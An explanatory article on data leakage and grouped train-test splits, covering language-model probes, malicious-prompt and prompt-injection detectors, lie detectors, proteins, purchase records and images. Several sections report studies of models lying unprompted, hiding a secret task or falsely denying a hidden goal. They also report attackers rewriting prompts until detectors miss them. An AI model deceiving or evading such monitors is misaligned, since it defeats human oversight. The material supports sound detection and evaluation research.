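Yen had used held-out accuracy to choose which layer's probe to apply to a new task. The task was to detect when the model replaced a fact in a source text with its own belief. With the row-level split, this method selected layer 20. On a controlled version of the task, the layer 20 probe had an AUC of 0.63, no better than many random directions, while the layer 28 probe had an AUC of 0.98.

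Yen rightly concludes that a layer should not be chosen by its accuracy under a leaky split. But fixing the split would not have led to choosing layer 28, because average accuracy with whole examples held out was lower there (0.82) than at layer 20 (0.88). The corrected score measures a probe's performance on new NQ-Swap examples, not on other datasets.

### Predicting the direction of the error

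Copies with the same label raise scores when they are split between training and test sets. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested this with probes that sort a language model's vocabulary into categories. It reports that 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant of the same word in training, such as a capitalised form, and variants usually belong to the same category. Keeping variants on the same side of the split lowered the probes' median balanced accuracy on Pythia-160M from 0.874 to 0.841.

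The direction of the error depends on how the two rows are related and whether their labels agree. The last two columns of the table give accuracy in per cent.

| Probe | Test row compared with its training partner | Labels | Split by row | Split by unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin, differences | exact negative | opposite | 84.5 | 56.5 |
| Kirin, single replies | similar | opposite | 21.75 | 54.2 |
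| Yen, layer 8 | similar | opposite | 24.4 | 56 |
| *Learning to Read Out* | similar | usually the same | 87.4 | 84.1 |

Researchers usually expect leakage to make a score too high. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which trains probes to separate immediate from long-term choices, keeps pairs together because a probe could otherwise use the shared question text as a shortcut. That is the right split, but when the two rows have opposite labels, the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Someone who looks for leaks only after a surprisingly good result would miss it. (A below-chance score doesn't prove that pairs have leaked, since Görgen and colleagues list other causes, including the class-balance shift in leave-one-out.)

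### Identical activations in different rows

A dataset can also contain duplicate rows that the researcher did not pair. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five language models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Probes distinguished the activations of the "honest" and "dishonest" versions almost perfectly.

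To test whether the probes were detecting dishonesty or just the fine-tuning, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two control versions on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe could tell these apart too, with an AUC suspiciously close to 1 in stratified folds. Comparing the activations number by number revealed identical vectors, some of them in both the training and test sets. Averaging activations over the tokens of short or formulaic replies can produce such copies.

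Zolfaghari then put each cluster of duplicates in a single fold. The AUC stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 from the first layer onwards in all five models, so the leak from duplicates can have added at most about 0.01. The two control versions were easy to tell apart even without it.

The honest and dishonest answers to a question also form a pair. Grouping by question lowered the main probes' AUC by less than 0.007 in most models and by no more than 0.019 in any. The classes are so easy to separate that a probe hardly needs to memorise individual questions.

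### Splitting by unit and counting crossings

The remedy is to split the data by the unit that generated the rows, before creating the rows. That unit is often the pair, but it can be larger. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses 340 sentence contexts, each filled with contrasting words such as "man" and "woman" and with neutral words such as "person". Keeping only the pairs together could still put a neutral sentence in a different fold from the pair that shares its context, so the study keeps each context in one fold.

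If one prompt has many replies, the prompt is the natural unit for splitting. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) split a collection of 2.8 million texts by context, such as the prompt or question. Comparisons can also form chains, so if one annotator compares reply A with B and another compares B with C, all three replies belong in one group.

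Researchers face the same problem when they create pairs by matching similar cases. *Assessment of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Accuracy via Matching* (2020) recommends matching first, then splitting without separating any matches. But matches can form chains, and in the extreme case these connect the whole dataset, so no split is possible. The paper's solution is to delete some matches until the chains break into small clusters.

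A split also has to stay the same throughout a project. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) draws from its preference datasets separately for three stages, two that produce the systems under test and one that evaluates them. It assigns each pair to a side of the split using a hash, a calculation that always turns the same content into the same number, so a pair can't switch sides when someone reorders the rows or changes the random seed. However, if the hash covers the prompt and both replies, two pairs with the same prompt can still end up on different sides.

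Before training, the researcher should count the units that appear on both sides:

crossing count = number of units with at least one row in training and at least one in test

The number of pairs split across folds must be zero, and Kirin recommends that the program not run otherwise. The July analysis found that none of its 40,000 pairs were split. The inner folds used for tuning need the same check.

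The count is only as reliable as the labels that identify the units. In a companion paper, Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found 195 mathematics items whose IDs came from row numbers. Different subjects reused the same numbers, and the items ended up spanning the split. A probe that picked the best of several answers scored 0.669 with these items and 0.627 without them. (Not all of this drop is leakage, because a new way of scoring ties lowered results by 0.006 to 0.008.)

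Duplicates cause the reverse problem. Identical rows can have different IDs and pass the check, so it helps to compare the activations as well as the IDs.

### Confidence intervals from whole units

Rows from one pair are not independent in the test set either. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test set with replacement and recalculating the score. Drawing whole pairs avoids treating each row as independent evidence, as drawing rows one by one would.

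With n pairs, two rows per pair and accuracy p, the approximate variance of the accuracy is

p(1 − p)(1 + r) / 2n

where r is the correlation between being right on one row and being right on the other. For the difference probe, r is 1, because it is right on −d exactly when it is right on +d. Scoring both rows adds no information, and drawing rows separately would make the interval too narrow by a factor of √2.

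For single replies, r can be negative because the probe may give both replies the same label when they look alike, getting one right and the other wrong. Kirin's July test of the single-reply probe had 8,000 pairs. Treating the 16,000 rows as independent would give a 95% interval of about ±0.8 points, but the published interval is ±0.5, which implies an r of about −0.5. Resampling whole units can therefore make an interval narrower as well as wider.

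The unit resampled for the interval can also be larger than the pair. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether a model uses a remembered preference only when it fits the situation. Several pairs can involve the same preference, so the benchmark resamples preferences with all their pairs. In the companion paper, Kirin resamples questions. One test compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, using 56 pairs from only 20 questions. The probe ranked the correct answer higher 48% of the time, with an interval from 31% to 66%, which is too wide to show whether the probe had learned anything useful.

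Clustering makes little difference when few rows share a unit. In one of Yen's tests, 67 positive examples came from 63 people, and resampling people gave an interval of 0.866 to 0.939, compared with 0.863 to 0.940 for resampling rows.

### Errors that survive a clean split

Kirin's best-known figure comes from a larger evaluator that read both replies and scored the first against the second. It chose the preferred reply in 95.2% of test pairs. None of these pairs had leaked from training, so the split does not explain the result. But the preferred reply always came first in the test. When Kirin repeated the test, accuracy was 94.8% in the original order and 19.5% with the replies swapped, so the evaluator was strongly biased towards whichever reply came first.

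The solution is to score both orders and keep the part that depends on the replies:

order-free score = [s(A, B) − s(B, A)] / 2

With this score, accuracy was 63.9%. The difference probe would automatically pass an order test, because swapping the replies always reverses its score, but leakage inflated its accuracy. It is therefore necessary to check both the order and the split.

Truncation can also distort the labels. In the companion paper, Kirin reran a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a limit of 224 generated tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that reached a readable result were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong in the first run were cut off before they finished. A probe trained on those shorter answers could learn to predict length instead of correctness, and this would work equally well on new questions.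 Truncating the input may also make both rows of a pair identical, if it removes the final reply from a long conversation.

Splitting also cannot remove a cue that tracks the label throughout the dataset. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model "knows" that it is being tested. When all the test prompts look like benchmark questions and all the ordinary prompts are casual, a probe can reach nearly 100% accuracy from the format alone. To address this, the paper uses prompts rewritten so that both formats appear under both labels.

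Zolfaghari's fine-tuned models have a similar problem. All the honest activations come from one version of the model and all the dishonest ones from another, so traces of the fine-tuning could help the probe. The direction that separated the two control versions overlapped little with the honesty direction, but removing it still raised the honesty probes' log-loss by 4% to 23%.

Rewording the questions reduced the AUC much more, to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari attributes this to the probes' dependence on surface wording. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their near-perfect scores on new questions, whose wording was also new. The models in the rewording test may have had different fine-tuning settings, because the original computing environment was lost. Testing those models on the original wording would show whether the rewording caused the drop.

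## Detectors of malicious prompts and lies: holding out a whole dataset

Developers often put a classifier in front of a language model to flag malicious prompts, such as requests for dangerous material or text meant to override the developer's instructions. Others train probes to detect when a model is lying. Both detectors must work on text from sources their developers never collected, but developers usually train and test them on the same pool of public datasets. Splitting contrast pairs correctly does not solve this problem, because each dataset can still supply both training and test prompts.

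This matters because many of the datasets contain a single class. If one contains only office emails and another only attacks from a competition, a classifier can label an email harmless just by recognising that it is an email. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) measures the same shortcut in a public set of brain scans, where the scans with and without tumours came from different sources. A classifier that read only the file headers separated the two classes with 95.9% balanced accuracy.

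Many benchmarks group prompts at a lower level than the dataset. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) keeps all variants of a source prompt on the same side of the split. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, compare ordinary stratified folds with stratified grouped folds that keep near-copies together. They previously used unstratified grouped folds, which made it hard to separate the effect of leakage from that of class imbalance. They also take the fact that their classifier's predictions scored at chance against shuffled labels as evidence against leakage, but any fixed set of predictions would do so, however much had leaked. The check works only if the classifier is retrained on the shuffled labels, as in the autism study.

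Leave-one-dataset-out cross-validation instead treats each whole dataset as a group and holds out one at a time.

### Eighteen datasets and four language models

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two of the datasets shared a system prompt, so Fomin merged them for testing. Of the resulting 17, six were entirely malicious, five entirely benign and six mixed, though two of the mixed ones were over 90% malicious.

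Given the published dataset sizes and class shares, a classifier that used only a prompt's source dataset, and always predicted that dataset's more common label, would be right about 90% of the time. Scoring each prompt by its dataset's share of malicious prompts would give an AUC of about 0.97.

Fomin trained logistic regression probes on activations from the end of the user's message. The table shows their AUCs for four language models.

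| Language model | 5-fold cross-validation | Leave one dataset out | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5.) The four models score almost the same under cross-validation, only slightly higher than perfect dataset recognition would give. Their scores differ widely when whole datasets are held out.

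For six datasets with an official test split, Fomin also compared accuracy on that split, after training on the same dataset, with accuracy when the whole dataset was held out. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

| Dataset | Dataset in training | Dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
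| Enron emails | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The two columns use different prompts. For Mosscap, the official split has 27,728 prompts, and the held-out score comes from a separate pool of 10,114. The deepset split has only 116 prompts, so its accuracy has a standard error of almost four points, and a gap of 2.5 points could be chance.

### Recognisable datasets and seven failed fixes

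Fomin tested whether activations reveal a prompt's source by training a second classifier to predict which dataset the prompt came from. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time on the raw activations that the main probe used, and 96.6% of the time on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right 14% of the time.

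Even similar datasets are recognisable. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) trained a classifier to tell three collections of chatbot conversations apart using only the users' text. It was 72.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

A dataset-identity classifier shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the malicious-prompt detector takes it. Fomin looked for shortcuts among the autoencoder features by checking whether each feature's weight survived the removal of any one dataset:

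retention = smallest value of (weight without dataset i) / (weight with all datasets)

Of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama-3.1-8B, 14 had retention below one half. But removing all features identified as shortcuts changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

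Fomin also tried seven standard fixes, but none came close to eliminating the gap. Training the probe's inputs to hide the dataset's identity raised the overall held-out score by 0.4 points, but the effects on individual datasets were large and unstable. Three ways of reweighting the prompts lowered the score by 0.5 to 1.0 points, and balancing the classes made almost no difference. Removing shortcut features from Gemma's probe helped most, adding 0.7 points.

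The most informative attempted fix removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified datasets. This lowered the held-out score by 1.75 points, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on one malicious dataset and falling by 34.4 on another. Removing 16 random directions barely changed the score. Fomin concludes that the directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those that identify malicious prompts. Some overlap is likely in this pool because, when every prompt in a dataset is malicious, the data can't be used to tell whether a feature marks the dataset or the attack. Removing features that mark the dataset may therefore also remove features that mark the attack.

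### What the gap combines

Dataset recognition is only one reason for a lower held-out score. The held-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that appears nowhere else in the pool, and a detector that uses no shortcuts could still miss it. Holding out the dataset also makes the training data less varied.

Fomin's leave-one-category-out test shows how much a probe's detection rate can depend on which datasets remain in training. Two of the datasets consist of plainly harmful requests. The probe detected 71.1% of these requests when each dataset was held out separately, but only 44.6% when both were held out together. The higher figure is the better estimate for a detector that will face new examples of a familiar category, and the lower figure is better for one that will face a new category.

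A matched baseline could keep the amount of training data equal by replacing some training prompts with prompts from the test dataset, as the drone audit did with flights. It couldn't separate recognizing the dataset from learning to detect attacks, because those prompts would teach the detector what both the dataset and its attacks look like. Shuffling labels dataset by dataset, as the autism study did child by child, would show how well the detector can do just by recognizing the dataset.

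The pooled AUC ranks prompts scored by 17 separately trained models. Fomin gave the two classes equal weight in training, which should limit the class-balance shift that distorts leave-one-out scores, but the models' scores may still be on different scales. The best threshold for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so some of the errors behind the accuracies in the second table, which use a threshold of 0.5, may come from poor calibration. Within the mixed datasets, where one model scores both classes, AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

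Released detectors have the same problem with thresholds. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the threshold of each of three detectors to give a 1% false-alarm rate on one dataset, then used the same threshold on others. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the test set. On average, they gave the missed attacks a 1% or lower probability of being malicious, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught few of them.

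To check whether single-class datasets explained the gap, Fomin calculated it for mixed datasets only. Without one that was 95% malicious, the gap averaged 12.5 accuracy points across the remaining five and ranged from 3.4 to 22.2. This is good evidence that single-class datasets don't explain the whole problem, although one of the five was still 91% malicious. Fomin also says that the overall gap of 8.4 points understates the problem, but that gap is in AUC and can't be compared directly with one in accuracy. The gap in mixed datasets could come from regularities within each dataset, such as malicious and benign prompts written in different styles, or from different definitions of "malicious".

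The held-out scores may even be too high for benign prompts. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts were exact copies shared between datasets, all of them benign. When one dataset is held out, the copies in other datasets stay in training, so leave-one-dataset-out does not eliminate this leak, although Fomin states that it does.

The published interval for the Llama AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, also understates the uncertainty, because it treats about 105,000 prompts as independent. For a claim about new datasets, the sample size is 17, the number of datasets. Accuracy on a held-out dataset averaged 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 16 points across datasets, so a rough 95% interval for the mean is 72% to 89%. Even this interval assumes the datasets are a random sample of the sources a detector will be used on. Results for a single dataset can also depend heavily on the language model. In one held-out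 dataset, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

### Holding out types of attack

A researcher with only one dataset can hold out types of example instead. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, which used probes to study how language models judge responsibility. They held out each of eight types of social scenario in turn, because scenarios of the same type share templates and background events. They also trained separate probes for Chinese and English, so that no probe was tested on a translation of a scenario it was trained on.

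Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, generated 5,441 synthetic prompts from templates and fine-tuned a small language model to detect the malicious ones. With a random 90:10 split of the training pool, accuracy was 100%. On a separate test set that included three types of attack withheld from training, it was 75.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points over three runs. Labelling every prompt malicious would have given 66.0%.

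In the random split, 70.1% of test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Akhi suggests that this may have contributed to the perfect score. Shared openings are hard to avoid in this dataset, because most prompts begin with one of 12 task templates. The separate test set gives a better idea of how much familiar wording helped, because it uses only new documents, attack sentences and harmless instructions.

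In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier detected every attack of the types it had trained on, even with new wording, but it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the harmless instructions inside documents. Without the withheld attacks, its accuracy on this test set would have been about 95%. New wording therefore explains roughly 5 points of the drop, and the withheld types explain the other 20. These shares depend on the mix of prompts in the test set. The classifier caught 88.1% of one withheld type but only 18.2% of another, so more prompts of the harder type would have lowered the score further.

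The amount of training data doesn't explain the drop, since accuracy was 76.2% with a quarter of the training prompts and 75.5% with all of them. Adding 24 examples of the two main withheld attack types to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on the remaining attacks of those types and the harmless prompts.

The classifier recovered partly by learning another shortcut. Akhi also wrote harmless prompts in formats that resembled those of the withheld attacks but didn't appear in the dataset. After the 24 examples were added, accuracy on the harmless prompts resembling the harder-to-detect type of attack fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. All the added examples were malicious, so the classifier learned to treat any format of this kind as a sign of an attack. The test set didn't reveal this because it contained no harmless prompts in such formats.

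A dataset is held out only if the detector never trained on it, so comparisons with released detectors need care. Akhi also tested several detectors on the human-written deepset prompts. Akhi's own classifier and two released ones each found fewer than half of the attacks, while a detector trained on other prompts from that dataset found 98.3%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore compares one released detector's published training data with the benchmark cited as evidence of its performance.

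### Where lie and truth probes transfer

Lie probes have a similar problem, because researchers usually have to induce the lies they train on. If they induce the lies with an instruction, the probe may learn to detect the instruction.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on one kind of truth and tested them on others. Probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored only about 0.55 in AUC on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. (The researchers chose the probes' layer and design by how well they transferred among the five kinds of truth, so those scores may be slightly too high.)

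The probes also scored about 0.55 on a dataset whose prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person. In this dataset, Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie because it goes against what the user expects. A probe trained on this dataset scored 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which is below chance but unsurprising, since its training labels were the reverse of literal truth.

Training on all the datasets together gave high scores on every one, so a single direction in the activations can separate truth from lies across them. But no dataset was held out, so the result can't show that the probe would detect a new kind of lie. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds may evade even broadly trained detectors.

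They can predict transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from a measure of similarity between two probes, w_A and w_B:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It makes sense that a probe transfers when its scores agree with those of a probe trained for the new dataset. But calculating the similarity requires training that second probe, so it can't forecast performance on a kind of lie for which nobody has labels.

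von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes rely on the prompt. They asked models factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Each system prompt then came with only one class of answer, like a single-class dataset. They next placed the true and false answers under the same role-play prompt, so the prompt no longer revealed the label. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column comes from a separate test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it.

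| What the probe trained on | Prompt reveals label | Same prompt for both | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories with a motive to deceive or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
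| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The two earlier probes that barely changed had trained on data in which the prompt did not predict the label. Scores fell below 0.5 partly because the true answer goes against the instruction under the role-play prompt, so a probe that detects obedience ranks the answers in reverse.

The new probe's perfect score in the last column was expected, because its training data included questions for which the instructions demanded the wrong answer. It had not trained on the role-play answers, so its score on them is better evidence. That score was 0.90 or above on all three language models tested. Other confounds probably remain. On one of the models, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on three tests for specific confounds but scored 0.171 when the role-play prompt was the same for both answers.

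A detector can also have a high average score and still fail on the lies that matter most. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector had an AUC of 0.94 on a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.98 on one with 70 billion. The models had been told to deceive in over 90% of the deceptive test replies. On the deceptive replies they gave without being told to, AUCs were between 0.53 and 0.72.

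Other tests on new data gave similarly weak results. Five deception probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) had AUCs of 0.57 to 0.72, and caught at most 7.5% of deceptive examples when false alarms were limited to 1%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained a detector to find false claims that two models both accept. Its AUC fell from 0.82 on familiar datasets to between 0.64 and 0.66 on unseen ones. Almost all the probes in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) scored far below chance on one dataset, with AUCs as low as 0.12.

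*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) proposes matching the probe to the type of deception. Choosing the best probe for each of ten datasets gave an average AUC of 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the choice used the test results. A developer would also have to know in advance which type of deception to expect.

Much broader training data can produce strong transfer. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 families of falsehoods, balanced by label and controlled for length. They tested the probes on AI agents that had secretly been given a second task. The best AUCs were 0.987 and 0.980 in two collections of simulated environments, slightly above those of the best monitors that read only the agents' actions. The probes also distinguished a model's false denial of a hidden goal from the same denial by a model without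 that goal, with an AUC of 0.995.

These results show that lie probes can transfer beyond their training datasets. The researchers adapted the method slightly to the tests, though, by using a more specific follow-up question in one collection because general questions caused false alarms. They also found that more training data improved detection, unlike in Akhi's experiment. But every training set in that comparison included all 28 families, so it doesn't show how much the variety of families contributed.

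### An adversary who adapts

Testing on a held-out dataset still does not measure how well a detector handles an adversary who adapts to it. The dataset's prompts are fixed before the test, whereas an attacker can change a prompt until the detector lets it through. The changed prompts depend on the detector, so no sample collected in advance can represent them. Fomin makes the same distinction and recommends adversarial testing as well. Biswas found that automatically rewritten attacks could push detectors' miss rates close to 100%, even though the rewriting system had no access to the detectors' internals.

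## Proteins, product descriptions and images: groups that must be inferred

Patient numbers, pair IDs and dataset names show which examples belong together, but many collections lack such labels. Two proteins may descend from the same ancestor, two clerks may order the same battery, and two shops may post the same photograph at different sizes. Splitting these examples at random causes the same leak as splitting one patient's recordings, so researchers have to infer the groups from the examples.

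Inferring groups requires a measure of similarity and a threshold. For proteins, the usual measure is sequence identity, the percentage of aligned positions where two sequences have the same amino acid. For images, it is often the distance between perceptual hashes. A perceptual hash is a short string of bits that summarises an image's pattern of light and dark, and the distance is the number of bits that differ.

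*Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method. The researcher links every pair of examples more similar than the threshold, groups examples that are connected directly or through other examples, and then makes an ordinary grouped split.

### Chains of similar examples

Suppose we link peptides (short chains of amino acids) that are at least 60% identical. Each letter below stands for one amino acid.

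| Peptide | Sequence | Identity with A | Identity with B | Identity with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | KLAKLAKKLA | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| B | KLAKLAKGIV | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| C | RWFKLAKGIV | 40% | 70% | 100% |

If A resembles B and B resembles C, linking puts all three in one group, even if A doesn't resemble C. This keeps every similar pair on the same side of the split, but it also keeps A and C together when those two alone could safely be separated.

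Another approach compares each example only with group centres. *GraphPart* (Teufel, Gíslason and colleagues, 2023) explains that the sequence-clustering program CD-HIT works this way. CD-HIT makes the longest sequence the first centre. Each later sequence joins the first group whose centre it resembles, or becomes a new centre if it resembles none. If A is the first centre, B joins it and C starts a new group. B and C can then end up on opposite sides of the split, although they are 70% identical.

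Butina clustering, the most popular method for molecules, starts with the example that has the most neighbours and groups it with them. B has the most here, so all three peptides go into one cluster. Adding a fourth peptide, D (RWFPNTKGIV), which is 70% identical to C and 40% identical to B, leaves B and C with two neighbours each. If the program picks B as the centre, A and C join it, and D forms its own cluster despite its similarity to C.

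Blake, Deane and Imrie (2026), in *On the limitations of molecular representations*, applied Butina clustering to about 20,000 molecules and found that separate clusters often contained very similar molecules, at both high and low thresholds. The use of centres may explain only part of this, because they clustered the molecules by fingerprints, which record small substructures, but checked the clusters by comparing whole structures. The rank correlation between fingerprint similarity and structural distance was −0.63, so molecules with quite different fingerprints can still have similar structures. A split therefore guarantees separation only by the measure used to build it.

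### When one group takes over

Linking every similar pair avoids the problem with centres, but chains of similar pairs can join most of a dataset into one group. Oga, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Mass*, found this in public collections of molecules used to train models that identify a compound from its mass spectrum. The usual rule links two molecules if their structural distance is below 10, where each unmatched single bond adds one and each unmatched double bond adds two. The field adopted this rule when the collection had about 29,000 molecules. When Oga and colleagues applied it to 227,690 molecules, one group contained 95.5% of them. Dividing that group would break the rule, so the test set can contain at most 4.5% of the molecules.

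A molecule outside the largest group was heavier than one inside it 88.1% of the time. Small molecules link up more easily because a distance of 10 allows a larger change relative to their size. The split therefore tests whether a model can handle heavier molecules as well as new structures. In samples of 10,000 molecules, the figure was only about 70% rather than 88.1%, so the same threshold produces a different kind of test as the collection grows. A threshold of five would remove some links and might break up the large group, but test molecules could then be much closer to training molecules.

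*A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) compares three ways of handling an oversized group. Lo-Hi removes molecules until a split is possible. GraphPart moves or removes sequences. Refnd can divide the group into densely linked communities, then drop any training example that still has a link to a test example. In the chain of three peptides, dropping B would let A and C go on opposite sides of the split.

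All three methods may discard data. Petti and Eddy (2022), in *Constructing benchmark test sets for biological sequence analysis using independent set algorithms*, point out that guaranteeing a limit on similarity between training and test sequences requires leaving some sequences out of both sets.

### A neural network loses its lead

Lavertu and colleagues tested Refnd on 11,059 peptides with known potency against *E. coli*. A protein language model, which they did not train further, converted each peptide into 960 numbers. A linear model and a small neural network then predicted potency from those numbers.

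The team compared a random split with two grouped splits at 50% identity, one using clusters from the program MMseqs2 and the other using Refnd. They repeated each split ten times and used the same amount of training data for all three. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured potency.

| Split | Linear model | Neural network | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 | 0.065 |
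| MMseqs2 | 0.553 | 0.575 | 0.022 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 | −0.011 |

The neural network's lead shrank under MMseqs2 and disappeared under Refnd. The linear model's small advantage in the last row may be chance, since each model's score varied by almost 0.04 from one split to another. Someone using the random split to choose a model would have picked the network for an advantage it didn't have on new peptide families.

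To see how much similarity remained, Lavertu and colleagues found each test peptide's closest match in the training set. Under the random split, many test peptides had an identical or nearly identical match. MMseqs2 still left a substantial share above the 50% limit, which they attribute to the shortcuts it takes to avoid comparing every pair. Refnd left only a few, which remained because its search for neighbours is also approximate. Achieving this separation meant leaving out a fifth of the data, so the average Refnd split used about 8,870 peptides.

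The researchers also divided the test peptides from one random split by their closest match. For the 1,494 peptides with a match of at least 80%, the network's correlation was 0.729 and the linear model's was 0.631. For the 231 with no match above 50%, the correlations were 0.498 and 0.448. Both models did much better on familiar families, and the network gained more. But it kept a lead of 0.05 on the unfamiliar ones, so leakage may not explain its whole advantage under the random split. (The conclusion of the paper gives 77% and 42% for these two groups, which matches neither model.)

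Lavertu and colleagues say the Refnd scores are probably more realistic. The closest-match results support this, but the team had no separate set of new families to check the scores against.

### Purchases that repeat

Exact matching avoids chains, because if A is identical to B and B to C, then A is identical to C. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) applies it to 1.26 million purchases by two US state governments, where the task is to assign a standard product code to a short description. Gupta grouped descriptions that were identical apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing. Under a random split, about 61% of test rows in each dataset had the same text as a training row.

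The table shows percentage accuracy for the most detailed codes. The California descriptions are short and heavily abbreviated, and the Washington ones are full product titles from Amazon.

| Model | California, random | California, grouped | Drop (points) | Washington, random | Washington, grouped | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 43.0 | 34.5 | 8.6 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 8.0 |
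| Naive Bayes | 45.9 | 40.8 | 5.1 | 78.9 | 76.4 | 2.5 |
| Fine-tuned transformer | 43.8 | 40.4 | 3.4 | 87.1 | 83.0 | 4.1 |
| Nearest class average | 23.3 | 21.9 | 1.3 | 73.0 | 69.8 | 3.2 |

Some drops differ from the subtraction by 0.1 because of rounding. Across all four levels of detail, grouping lowered the accuracy of the three simpler models by 0.8 to 8.6 points. The nearest-neighbour model lost the most because it copies the code of the most similar training description, and a random split often puts an identical description in the training set. On the Washington data, it tied with the transformer under the random split but was 3.6 points behind under the grouped split.

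These drops are smaller than one might expect from the random split alone. Under that split of the California data, the transformer was right on 54.0% of the test descriptions it had seen in training and 29.6% of new ones. Under the grouped split, its accuracy was 40.4%, even though every test description was new.

Gupta attributes the difference to opposing effects. Grouping makes the test set harder by removing descriptions that also appear in training, but near-copies and shared brand names remain. Gupta adds that grouping leaves the training set more varied, which helps the model. This last point is doubtful, because the grouped training set should contain fewer different descriptions. With 80% of rows in training, a description that occurs three times has a 99% chance of appearing in training under a random split, but an 80% chance under a grouped split.

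A more likely reason is that the new descriptions differ between the two splits. Under a random split, a common description almost always has a copy in the training set, so the new ones are mostly rare purchases. A grouped split also holds out common purchases, which may be easier to classify because the training set contains many similar products.

We therefore can't correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount for leakage, and the researcher has to rerun the evaluation with the right split. The drop depends on both the model and the dataset. Naive Bayes lost more than the transformer in California but less in Washington.

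The right split also depends on how people will use the classifier. Organisations often buy the same things again, and about half of the purchases in California's last year repeated earlier descriptions. A split by time keeps those repeats, as real use would. Gupta's commercial system looks up repeated items first and sends only the rest to a classifier. In one month, reviewers accepted 32.4% of the 1,084 suggestions for these. That is close to the 31.9% that naive Bayes scored on new descriptions under the random split, and well below the 40.8% it scored under the grouped split. The match may be partly coincidence, because the commercial system uses different product categories, and acceptance rates at its three client organisations varied by about nine percentage points.

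### Copied photographs and copied labels

In *E-Waste-Bench*, Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 328,239 photographs of data-centre hardware, such as hard drives and network cards. They first linked all similar images, which merged 76,558 product shots with white backgrounds into one group. They then built each group around a centre instead, adding an image if its 64-bit hash differed from the centre's by at most six bits. This reduced the largest group to 943 images.

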